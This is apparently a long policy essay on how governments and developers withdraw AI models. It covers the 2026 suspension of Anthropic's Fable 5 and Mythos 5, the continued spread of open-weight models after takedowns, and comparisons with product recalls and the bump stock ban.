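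President Trump tried to rule this out in NSPM-11, a national security memorandum he issued on 5 June, a week before the order against Fable 5. The memorandum, as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

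A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

That ability also makes a hosted model easy to withdraw. If the military gets its own copy of the weights, or a contract that forbids the developer to interfere, the developer will have to persuade the Pentagon to stop using a faulty version. The government could still order its agencies to stop, but withdrawal would then depend on the judgment of the customer with the strongest reasons to keep using the model.

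### The allies' reaction

Foreign politicians drew much the same conclusion about their own countries. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5 when a foreign government switched it off (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure a country doesn't control. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody, but said that Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify, according to the Grenada Chronicle.

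Some of this was politics, since few hospitals can have depended on a model that had been public for three days. But the EU's dependence on foreign technology is real. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, cites EU figures showing that the bloc gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside. On 3 June, nine days before the shutdown, the European Commission had proposed a package of laws to reduce this dependence, so the episode strengthened a policy already under way.

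A writer for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes that Washington meant to cut Europe off. On this reading, officials wanted to deal with a safety problem and export control was the only legal tool at hand, which is why the order was about foreigners at all. Americans lost the models too. That seems the better explanation of what officials intended, but it won't reassure a government in Paris or Ottawa, which loses access whatever the motive. (Lawyers also doubt that export law covers the remote use of a model whose weights never leave the country.)

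### Responses short of a shutdown

Well before such cases arose, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a range of responses that a developer can combine according to the danger. *Deployment corrections* borrows from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents, and its framework covers only models whose developers still control access.

| Response | Examples from the framework | Counterpart in June 2026 |
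|---|---|---|
| Limit who may use the model | Block certain users, or admit only an approved list | The ban on foreign nationals; the approved list for Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Limit how often | Cap the number of requests per hour | None |
| Limit functions | Filter outputs, stop customers from fine-tuning, reduce autonomy | The new classifier on Fable 5 from 1 July |
| Limit purposes | Prohibit high-stakes applications, cut off access to outside tools | None |
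| Shut the model down | Take it off the market, power it off, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Both models on 12 June |

The government asked for a limit on users, but the result was a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues had foreseen the difficulty of limiting access. A developer can identify paying customers fairly easily, but people who reach the model through another company's product are harder to identify, and the developer may need identity checks and data from that company. Nationality is even harder to establish, because a developer that knew every corporate customer would still have to find out which of their employees were foreign. The approved list of 26 June avoided this problem because Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of the listed organizations and of Anthropic, as *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie,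 2026) shows from the letter. The exemption changed the rule and needed no new technology, so in principle the government could have made it two weeks earlier.

The framework also recommends listing in advance the customers, such as emergency services, who should keep access when everyone else loses it. In one of the invented scenarios in *Deployment corrections*, however, a developer decides against keeping approved customers online because attackers could break into their accounts and misuse the model.

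A limit on functions eventually allowed Fable 5 to return, but it took more than two weeks to build, test and agree on. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing an incident from repairing its cause, and accept that a repair may take time. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have contained the problem on 12 June with a milder measure. It could perhaps have made its existing filters much stricter over the weekend, though this would have blocked a lot of ordinary programming. But the researchers had got around those filters, so officials had some reason to prefer a measure that didn't depend on them. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct, however, even the milder measure would have been stronger than the danger justified.

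The framework is mainly a guide for developers, who would judge the severity of an incident themselves and tell the authorities. It doesn't settle who decides, and O'Brien and colleagues leave disputes about what counts as a dangerous capability to others. In June the government judged the severity and the developer disagreed. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each way around a model's safeguards on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would at least have given the two sides specific points to argue about. By Anthropic's account the Amazon finding would score low on the first point, while the officials who spoke to Fox Business would presumably have scored it high.

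### The price of using the switch

Withdrawing a hosted model is technically about as easy as a recall can be. Anthropic needed a few hours and reached every user it served. It could also reverse the withdrawal when the government changed its position, which a carmaker can't do once it has crushed its cars.

Customers had more work to do. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated workflow that might call the two models. Some software switches to a developer's newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. Moving the work to Opus 4.8 could require rechecking customer contracts, data rules and validation procedures.

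All this happened after only three days of use. O'Brien and colleagues give two earlier examples of quick shutdowns, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's Galactica, which lasted three days. They point out that neither had time to become part of other people's products, and worry that companies will hesitate to pull models that have. The June case, like these two, is good evidence that a developer can shut down a new model at short notice, but the Pentagon's seven months are a better guide for a model that businesses have relied on for a year. Withdrawal therefore becomes more disruptive with time, and a regulator who hesitates over an uncertain danger may face a harder decision a few months later.

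Shutting down a model can also make later withdrawals reach fewer users. Customers and governments that have lost a model once have a reason to choose one that nobody can take away, which often means downloading the weights. Mistral, the company many European politicians wanted to support in June, publishes the weights of some of its best models. Nolan quotes Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who expects unilateral control to give Washington more leverage in the short term but to encourage allies to depend less on American AI in the long term. That shift will probably be slow, since the United States and China together hold roughly 90% of the world's AI computing capacity and the best European models are behind the American ones.

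Substitutes reduce the first problem and probably the second. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model, and to require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback ready. The Pentagon has moved in this direction by using several companies' models. A hospital that has already tested a second model can lose its main one overnight without much harm, and a regulator who knows this can act sooner.

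A fallback model helps less if it has the same fault as the model it replaces, as with regrettable substitution in chemicals. In the most alarming scenario in *Deployment corrections*, the developer brings back an earlier model only after checking whether it is also dangerous. There was no such pause in June. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same software flaws in Anthropic's own tests.

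## Withdrawing models whose weights are public

Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours because no customer had the weights. Models with public weights have been harder to withdraw. Meta sent takedown notices after one of its models leaked, Microsoft deleted a model it had just published, and the official page for a model from the video-generation company Runway disappeared. Other people kept copies of all three in circulation.

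### Three models that stayed in circulation

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face too, and Meta sent takedown requests.

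In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, a contractor asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl for infringing Meta's copyright. The contractor had looked at a sample of other users' copies of the repository and believed that most or all of the copies also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. But llama-dl was a tool for downloading LLaMA, so taking it down had no effect on the BitTorrent copies or on people who already had the weights. That June the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) complained to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that anyone in the world could get the model. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to track the model's spread.

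Meta soon had little reason to keep trying to withdraw the first LLaMA, because in July 2023 it published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. Unofficial copies of the first LLaMA stayed on Hugging Face for years.

Microsoft moved much faster. Its researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the weights and reposted them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft also had a weaker legal position than Meta because it had released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files and has no clause for revoking that permission.

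The cloud company OctoAI began hosting WizardLM-2 at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, written after the withdrawal, OctoAI still invited customers to try the model. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the French model that Microsoft had started from, so a regulator searching cloud services for "WizardLM" would have missed it. Another host, Novita AI, still advertised access under the original name in October 2025 on its *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b* page. In July 2026, more than two years after Microsoft published the model for a few hours, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page offered a copy that people had downloaded 9,808 times in the past month.

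Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway made with funding from Stability AI, had been public for much longer. Its Hugging Face page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, held files that were almost two years old in July 2024 and disappeared at the end of August. Stanford researchers had found child sexual abuse images in the model's training dataset, and people were using the model to make more. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), by AI safety experts who had been pressing hosting sites about the model, attributes the removal to that pressure. Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down, and Runway did not reply, so the reason remains unconfirmed.

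People downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the month before it disappeared. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, kept offering it and hundreds of derivatives, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. By 7 September a volunteer had put a replacement on Hugging Face. In the site's forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, one user asked about the missing original and another recommended the replacement, saying it had the same content.

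The replacement copy of Stable Diffusion v1-5 became one of the most popular models on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used the site's internal logs, counting at most one download per user per day. Among models posted between August 2024 and August 2025, the replacement ranked second, with 2.4% of downloads, and an archive copy of the same model ranked fifth, with 1.1%. Together they had 3.5%, more than the top-ranked model, DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%. The logs treat the copies as new models, although the weights date from 2022. People were still maintaining mirrors in the summer of 2026, including the one on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* page.

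These cases are good evidence for Bengio and colleagues' claim that releasing weights is irreversible. WizardLM-2 shows that a release can't be undone even after a few hours. The cases provide almost no evidence on their other claim, that removing a model from the big hosting sites deters casual misusers. After the official pages for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and WizardLM-2 were removed from Hugging Face, the site let other people post the same files under nearly the same names. A casual user only had to change one line in a program or read one forum reply to find them. The claim may well be true, since a person who has to find a working BitTorrent link will often give up, but testing it would take a case in which the site removed the copies too.

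### How quickly people stop using old models

The previous official page matters less if people soon lose interest in the model anyway. The best figures on this come from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The original had 6 million downloads in August 2024. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 3.77 million downloads of the replacement in April 2025, apparently for the preceding month, and 2.36 million in November. All three numbers lie close to a curve that halves every eleven months. At that rate, about a tenth of the downloads, or some 600,000 a month, would remain after three years.

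The curve shows no sudden drop when the original disappeared. It leaves out the archive copy, which had nearly half as many downloads as the replacement in Longpre and colleagues' count. If that proportion held in April 2025, the two copies together had about 5.5 million downloads a month, close to what the original had before it disappeared. The two sources count downloads differently, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the takedown reduced use very little.

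Use of other models has fallen at quite different speeds. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosted models. The table compares some of its figures with those for Stable Diffusion. The last column assumes a steady decline, but two measurements are not enough to show that the decline was steady.

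| What was measured | Start | End | Time to halve at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (the original, then its main replacement) | Over 6 million, August 2024 | 2.36 million, November 2025 | About 11 months |
| Downloads of the replacement for its inpainting version, which fills in parts of a picture | 3.31 million, April 2025 | 476,000, November 2025 | About 2.5 months |
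| DeepSeek's share of open-model use on OpenRouter | 75.6%, June 2025 | 31.1%, January 2026 | About 5.5 months |

DeepSeek's falling share doesn't mean that its models handled fewer requests, because total use of open models was growing. Downloads of the inpainting model may have fallen steeply because one widely used program stopped fetching it automatically each time it ran. Many downloads come from software that does this, so a change to one program can remove a large part of the count overnight.

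Whether Meta's Llama models are falling out of use depends on the measure. In January 2025 they handled 37.4% of the text processed by the ten leading open models on OpenRouter. By August no Llama model was left in the top ten. Yet total Llama downloads on Hugging Face rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, and 11% of new derivatives in February 2026 were still based on Llama. OpenRouter's customers leave quickly because they can switch models by changing a name in their settings, whereas a developer who has fine-tuned Llama for a particular job has to repeat the work with another model.

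Researchers disagree about which of these measures to trust. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its customers are a narrow group and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere. They prefer Hugging Face downloads, excluding those of models more than a year old. They argue that automatic software produces most downloads of older models and that hardly anybody uses the downloaded copies. One popular program for running models, for example, downloads an obsolete Meta model only for its own tests. Lambert and Brand worry that download counts can understate use as well as overstate it, because a company may download a model once, store it, and serve it to any number of customers.

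Scientific papers provide a record that software can't inflate. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, and separated papers that had used a model in their research from those that only mentioned it. Use typically rose for some time after release, peaked and then fell. For models released in 2019 the peak came after 4.0 years, and for those released in 2023 after 1.5 years. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the period in which use stays at or above half its peak, and finds that it gets 23% shorter with each later year of release. If L is the lifespan of models from one year, those released n years later have a lifespan of

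L × 0.77ⁿ

so a model released three years later lasts less than half as long. Researchers take months to write and publish, which means that actual use peaked earlier than the papers suggest. Trišović also leaves out models whose use was still rising.

Trišović found that a model's release year predicted its lifespan far better than whether its weights were open. Scientists can keep running an open-weight model indefinitely, but apparently most don't want to. This supports the idea that ordinary use fades without any withdrawal order. A reasonable guess from these figures is that casual use of an open model halves in a few months to a year once better models are available, while use inside products and derivatives lasts for years. None of the figures separates out people who want a model for a harmful purpose.

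Derivatives also make it hard to tell when people have stopped using a model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), which mapped how models on Hugging Face descend from one another, found that a model's descendants usually have more total downloads than the model itself, often far more. People had deleted 1,612 of the 33,870 source models in the map, so deletion is fairly common, but it doesn't remove a model's descendants.

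*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) shows cumulative downloads climbing steeply after a launch and then leveling off. A regulator who takes six months to decide would therefore often act after most people who would ever download the model had done so. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an exception, with millions of downloads a month in its third year.

### Hosting sites and clouds

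Hugging Face could have done much more against the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, most simply by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and identical files always have the same one. The volunteer who wrote Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* page says the file there has the same hash as Runway's original. Hugging Face could automatically find and block every file with that hash.

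The same page links to a compressed version, which has a different hash. It would serve someone looking for the model just as well, but the automatic check would miss it. Such conversions are now a large part of the supply. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mostly repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22% of downloads of recent models. This partly helps a regulator, because those three accounts are easy to find and their cooperation would cover more downloads than almost any developer's. Smaller accounts could replace them, but users would need time to learn which ones to trust.

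Regulators have a harder time compelling hosting sites in other countries to remove a model. Lambert and Brand mention ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face, as another place where people get open models in significant numbers. Civitai's refusal to act on Stable Diffusion shows that even an American site may not follow another site's example without a legal order.

Cloud companies have more control over access to larger models, because few people can run those on their own machines. Casper and colleagues accept that ending a hosted service can make an open-weight model much less accessible. Llama's disappearance from OpenRouter's top ten shows how fast use of hosted copies can fall when customers have something better. An order to stop hosting a model would presumably reduce use at least as quickly at the companies that obeyed it. But it is hard to know which companies host which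 models, as OctoAI's choice of name illustrates. New services also appear quickly. Lambert and Brand report that a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi reached 27.2% of open-model use on OpenRouter within about a month of its release, without a matching number of downloads on Hugging Face.

The American debate of 2026 over Chinese open-weight models was largely about whether to use these points of control. By early December it seems to have led to no general ban on hosting or downloading the models. American companies can still offer Kimi K3, and anyone can still download it.

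China's government has direct authority over the developers of most of these models, and it is not trying to recall them either. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. If Beijing adopts the draft, the controls could slow or prevent the publication of a future model without affecting GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The exemption is sensible, since a Chinese export ban on a file that people in other countries already have would accomplish very little. It also means that the United States could not count on this law to help withdraw a Chinese model after its release.

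### App stores and the DeepSeek case

Most people who use a Chinese open-weight model do so through an app rather than by downloading its weights, and governments can get an app removed fairly easily. In late January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and on 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

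The weights of DeepSeek-R1, the model behind the app, stayed on Hugging Face throughout. In the same week, Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their cloud services. An Italian company could therefore use the model through an American host or on its own computers without sending anything to DeepSeek. By May 2026, R1 had 24.8 million downloads, the most of any open language model in its size class on Lambert and Brand's list.

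The Italian measure still suited the authority's concern, which was where people's data went, because someone who runs R1 on a private machine sends no data to China. If the authority had been worried about what the model could do, such as giving dangerous medical advice, the same order would have dealt with only one of many ways to get that advice. A regulator therefore has to decide whether the fault is in the service or in the weights before choosing where to act.

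South Korea's regulator took a milder approach. On its advice, DeepSeek stopped offering new downloads of the app in February 2025, but people who had already installed it could keep using it. In the EU's terms, this was a withdrawal without a recall. The app returned to the stores in April, after DeepSeek changed some of its privacy practices. The withdrawal gave the regulator time to get these changes from DeepSeek, which wanted Korean customers and so had a reason to negotiate that a volunteer reposting a deleted model does not have.

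### Commercial users and chips

Companies that build products on an open-weight model have more to lose than hobbyists, so several writers expect them to obey a ban, but there is little direct evidence on whether they would. Their stored copies don't show up in download statistics, and many may not know which model they depend on. For example, a firm might buy customer-service software from a supplier that uses a fine-tuned model from an individual's Hugging Face account, which puts the firm three steps from the original developer. Tse and colleagues warn that products built on the same open model share its flaws and may fail together.

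Governments have had more success with their own staff. Australia and Taiwan, among others, barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025. An employer can inspect the machines it owns and discipline people who ignore the rule, so such a ban is more like the Pentagon's instructions to stop using Claude than a public recall. Governments could extend the ban to suppliers through purchasing rules that require them to say which models are in their products and to replace a withdrawn model within a set time.

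Chips are the least useful point of control for a model that has already been released. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Many of these run on a good laptop, and no government is going to collect people's laptops. The largest models need specialized chips, but data centres have already installed millions of these and use them for other work too. A chip supplier can't tell from an order whether the buyer intends to run a withdrawn model.

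Chip controls can affect future models. A US rule introduced on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could delay the successor to Kimi K3 without affecting any existing copy of Kimi K3. A delay might keep Kimi K3 in use for longer, because people leave a model when a better one appears.

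### Weights that a developer could trace or revoke

Developers could reduce these problems in future releases by distributing weights in ways that record who has them, identify where a derivative came from, or even check whether a copy may still run. Each method would remove some of what people value in open weights, and the methods that make withdrawal most effective would remove the most.

The mildest option is to record who downloads a model. Some developers, including Meta, already require users to accept conditions or share their contact details before downloading. Longpre and colleagues found that such models accounted for 3.6% of downloads in 2025, up from almost none in 2022. If a model proved faulty, the developer could write to everyone on the list, and consumer recalls suggest that direct notice works far better than a public announcement.

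However, a register lists only the people who got the model directly from its developer. Meta approved every researcher who officially received LLaMA, and the model still leaked within a week. More ordinarily, people get a model from somebody who has repackaged it. One of the ten most downloaded new models in Longpre and colleagues' ranking was a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.2 posted by another group, and a notice to the people who had registered with Meta would not have reached most of its users. Registration would also exclude people who need anonymity, and a developer could refuse applicants for bad reasons. These drawbacks seem modest for a powerful model but excessive for a small one that students use.

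Developers could strengthen a register by giving each recipient a slightly different file. Small changes to the weights, too minor to affect the model's answers, would serve as a watermark linking a leaked copy to its recipient. This might have identified whoever leaked LLaMA, or deterred them from leaking it. But the watermark would have to survive attempts to remove it. Tse and colleagues write that users can strip labelling built into weights by fine-tuning the model, editing the weights directly or changing how the model runs. They are discussing marks on a model's output, such as a hidden signal that a picture is AI-generated, but altering the weights may also damage an identifying mark in them. Two recipients could also compare their files to see where they differ.

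Individual watermarks give every recipient's file a different hash, so a hosting site can no longer find copies by searching for one known hash. Users also can't check that their file is authentic and undamaged by comparing its hash with a published one. The method suits a release to a few hundred approved researchers, but it makes little sense for a public download, where a thief can register under a false name.

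Tracing derivatives back to their origin preserves more openness, because the developer doesn't have to restrict anything. At present it mostly depends on the honesty of the people who post the derivatives. They can name the model they started from when they post on Hugging Face, and Lambert and Brand use these labels to count derivatives. The labels are often missing or incomplete, and Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to fill the gaps for 2,875 of the most downloaded models. Language models are particularly hard to trace because people keep building on one another's versions. In the map of Hugging Face models, more than 96% of vision models were one step away from an original, compared with 55% of language models.

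Investigators can also compare the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative remains much closer to its parent than unrelated models are to each other. A model's behaviour can provide further evidence. In 2024 a Chinese team found that a model released by Stanford students could read ancient characters on bamboo slips, a skill it could hardly have learned except from the team's unpublished data. The students took the model down and apologized. Distillation is much harder to prove, because the two models share no weights. With better tracing, a hosting site could identify which pages to remove, but not who had already downloaded from them.

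Only control over the hardware would let a developer revoke a copy. The developer would encrypt the weights and give the key only to chips that could prove they were running approved software. These chips would decrypt the weights internally and never let the user see them. To withdraw the model, the developer would stop issuing keys, and every copy would stop working the next time it needed one. This would be a full recall, almost as quick as Anthropic's.

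Some data-centre processors can already run programs in a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read. But people with physical access to a chip have repeatedly broken such protection. In October 2025 researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors. Someone who did this to a locked model would need to succeed only once, because the decrypted weights would then be as easy to copy as LLaMA's. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that people can, with enough effort, undo any training that makes safeguards harder to remove, so the realistic aim is to make the work burdensome.

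A locked model would also lack most of the benefits of open weights. Researchers could not examine its internal workings, a hospital could not adapt it freely, and nobody could run it on an old computer. Users would depend on the developer and the chip manufacturer not to cut them off, a dependence that worried European and Canadian politicians when Fable 5 became unavailable. In practice, it would be like a hosted model running on the customer's premises. That might still appeal to a bank that wants to keep its data on site and doesn't mind others controlling its access to the model.

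Casper and colleagues also list staged release among the methods that need more research. The developer first gives people partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and can change the safeguards or cancel the release before the weights are out. Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3, whose weights it held back for two weeks. During such a delay, the first serious faults may turn up while the developer can still switch the model off, though the weights are no easier to withdraw once published. Outsiders have needed much longer than two weeks to find some faults. The Stanford researchers reported on Stable Diffusion's training data more than a year after the model came out.

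### How to measure what a takedown removes

Hugging Face, with help from a few cloud companies, could find out how much use a takedown removes. Comparing downloads before and after isn't enough, because use of an old model would have fallen anyway. Researchers would need a comparison group of models of similar age, size and purpose that nobody withdrew. If U₀ and U₁ are the use of the withdrawn model before and after, and C₀ and C₁ are the same figures for the comparison group, then

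share of use removed = 1 − (U₁ ÷ U₀) / (C₁ ÷ C₀)

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, U₁ ÷ U₀ is 3.77 million ÷ 6 million, or 0.63, counting only the main replacement. The takedown removed 37% of use if downloads of similar image models held steady over those eight months, and none if they also fell to 0.63 of their earlier level. No one has published this comparison, so either could be true.

U₁ has to include every copy and derivative, or the formula will count people who moved to another page as people who stopped. Hugging Face could find identical copies by hash and altered ones by comparing weights. It also has the logs to count users instead of raw downloads, as Longpre and colleagues did. Cloud companies would have to report the amount of text or number of images produced by every open model they host, not only the ten most popular. A site that had decided to remove a large group of harmful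 derivatives could learn more by removing them in random order over several weeks and comparing those already removed with those still up.

Private use would remain the largest gap. Researchers could estimate part of it for image models, because some popular programs for running Stable Diffusion write the model's hash into every picture they save. They could sample pictures posted online and track how often a withdrawn model's hash appears, somewhat as atmospheric scientists track CFC-11. But many websites delete this data on upload, and people who make illegal images rarely post them where researchers can look. Text from a language model normally carries no such code, so the best measure for those models may be a survey of companies and individual users, which would depend on their willingness to admit they had kept the file.

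## What an incomplete withdrawal achieves

How much harm a takedown prevents depends on which users stop using the model, as well as how many. Ending 95% of a model's use would prevent most of the harm if that harm is spread across all users, but could prevent much less if it comes mostly from the few with the least reason to stop.

### A calculation with two kinds of user

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people and companies each run a copy of an AI model. Of these, 9,990 are well-meaning and cause harm only by accident, for instance by passing on the model's bad advice. The other ten use it for crimes. After the model is ordered withdrawn, 95% of the well-meaning operators and one of the ten criminals stop running it.

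The completion rate is then 94.9%. If operators within each group cause equal harm, accidental harm falls by 95% and deliberate harm by 10%. The completion rate barely depends on what the criminals do. It would still be 94.9% if none of them stopped, and 95.0% if all ten did.

The effect on total harm depends on how much of it is accidental. If that share is a, then

share of harm removed = 0.95a + 0.10(1 − a)

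The withdrawal removes 94% of the total harm when accidents cause 99% of it, and 11% when accidents cause 1%. It removes at least half only if accidents cause at least 47% of the harm.

The formula suits harms that add up, such as thefts. For a catastrophe, the chance of it happening at all matters more. If each of the ten criminals independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one of them gives up, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year falls from 9.6% to 8.6%.

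The nine who keep the model may still do less with it. The table changes one assumption at a time, again with invented numbers.

| What happens to the criminals | Deliberate harm removed |
|---|---|
| One stops and nine carry on as before | 10% |
| The nine lose three months finding another copy or host | 32.5% in the first year, 10% after that |
| Running the model costs more, and four of the nine give up | 50%, while the cost stays high |
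| Without updates or help, the nine succeed a fifth less often each year | 28% in the first year, 42% in the second |
| All ten switch to an equally capable model | None |

Delay helps most when defenders can use the time, for example to patch the software flaws that a model is good at finding. It does little against someone who is planning a single attack and can wait. Higher costs deter people who want a profit. A fraudster who makes $500 a month using the model will give up if running it costs $600.

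Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, sorts malicious actors by six attributes, including skill, money, infrastructure and how long they can wait. Zhang intends the attributes for testing models before release, but they also suggest who would give up after a withdrawal. Someone without hardware loses access when hosting companies drop the model, and someone without much skill can't fix the software when it breaks, but neither problem would stop a state weapons programme.

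Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most misuse of the largest open-weight models, because running and adapting these models takes so much computing power and expertise. If they are right, making these models even harder to use would deter few misusers, except those who rent access from a host.

### A recall that owners had every reason to obey

The Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play was an inclined sleeper in which babies died, often after rolling onto their side or stomach. Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million on 12 April 2019. Parents had no reason to want a sleeper that might kill their child, yet by the end of 2020 the company had accounted for only 395,239, or about 8%, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2022) to Fisher-Price's parent company, Mattel.

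Many owners apparently did not know about the recall. Kids In Danger and the consumer group US PIRG surveyed day care facilities that summer, and one in ten of the 376 that replied still used recalled sleepers, either the Rock 'n Play or a similar product. Most staff were surprised to hear of the recall, HuffPost reports, and one day care got rid of its sleepers as soon as it found out. Kids In Danger (2019) partly blames the continued use on confusion over a warning Fisher-Price issued a week before the recall, which led some parents to think the sleeper was safe if they used it properly.

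The remedy was also poor. In CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock 'n Play* (2023), a commissioner complained that only people who had bought the sleeper within a six-month window could get a refund. Everyone else was offered a voucher for other Fisher-Price products, after a wait of three to four months. The commissioner had owned a Rock 'n Play and threw it away rather than take the voucher. The company presumably never counted that sleeper, though it was no longer a danger.

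By January 2023 people had reported about 100 deaths in the sleepers, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023). About 70 of the reports came after the recall. Most of those deaths had apparently happened before it, but at least eight happened afterwards. Fisher-Price says it could not confirm the circumstances in some cases, or that the product was a Rock 'n Play.

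If the other 92 or so babies died while the sleeper was on sale, between September 2009 and April 2019, there were nearly ten deaths a year. From the recall to January 2023 there were about two a year. By this rough comparison, annual deaths fell by more than three quarters, although the recall's completion rate was only about 8%. The true fall may be smaller, because the eight deaths are a minimum and many earlier deaths took years to come to light. Ending sales would also have caused part of the fall, since babies outgrow a sleeper within months.

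The Rock 'n Play recall and the end of sales together probably saved many lives. Similarly, ending PFOS production lowered the levels in people's blood even though the ground stayed contaminated. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness* defines an effective recall as one that makes consumers safer, and the Rock 'n Play's completion rate was a poor measure of that. But better notice and a full refund for everyone might well have prevented some of the later deaths, because the remaining owners would have cooperated.

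### A ban on something owners wanted to keep

A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire nearly as fast as a machine gun. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with them to kill 58 people. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) then reclassified bump stocks as machine guns. Owners had to destroy them or hand them in, without compensation, and anyone who kept one from 26 March 2019 risked up to ten years in prison. ATF estimated that the public held between 280,000 and 520,000 bump stocks, but had no record of who owned them.

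By 4 April, owners had given up 582 bump stocks to ATF, according to records that The Washington Times (2019) obtained. The agency held another 98 as evidence, from people who wanted them back if a court overturned the ban. The total of 680 is less than a quarter of 1% of even the low estimate.

Actual compliance was certainly higher. ATF encouraged owners to destroy the devices themselves, and most were plastic that a hammer could break. Washington state offered $150 for each one and took in about 1,000 before the money ran out. PBS's *Bump stocks are turned in or destroyed as ban takes effect* puts the usual price at $150 to $250, so some owners evidently gave theirs up for roughly what it had cost. Nobody knows how many others destroyed or hid theirs.

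The Texas dealer RW Arms destroyed more than 73,000 unsold bump stocks under the supervision of federal agents. Including these with the documented surrenders would make the total more than forty times as large, though none of them came from individual owners. According to The Trace, the dealer had spent months advertising bump stocks with a countdown clock to the ban. An AI regulator that announced a withdrawal three months ahead could likewise expect a rush to download the model.

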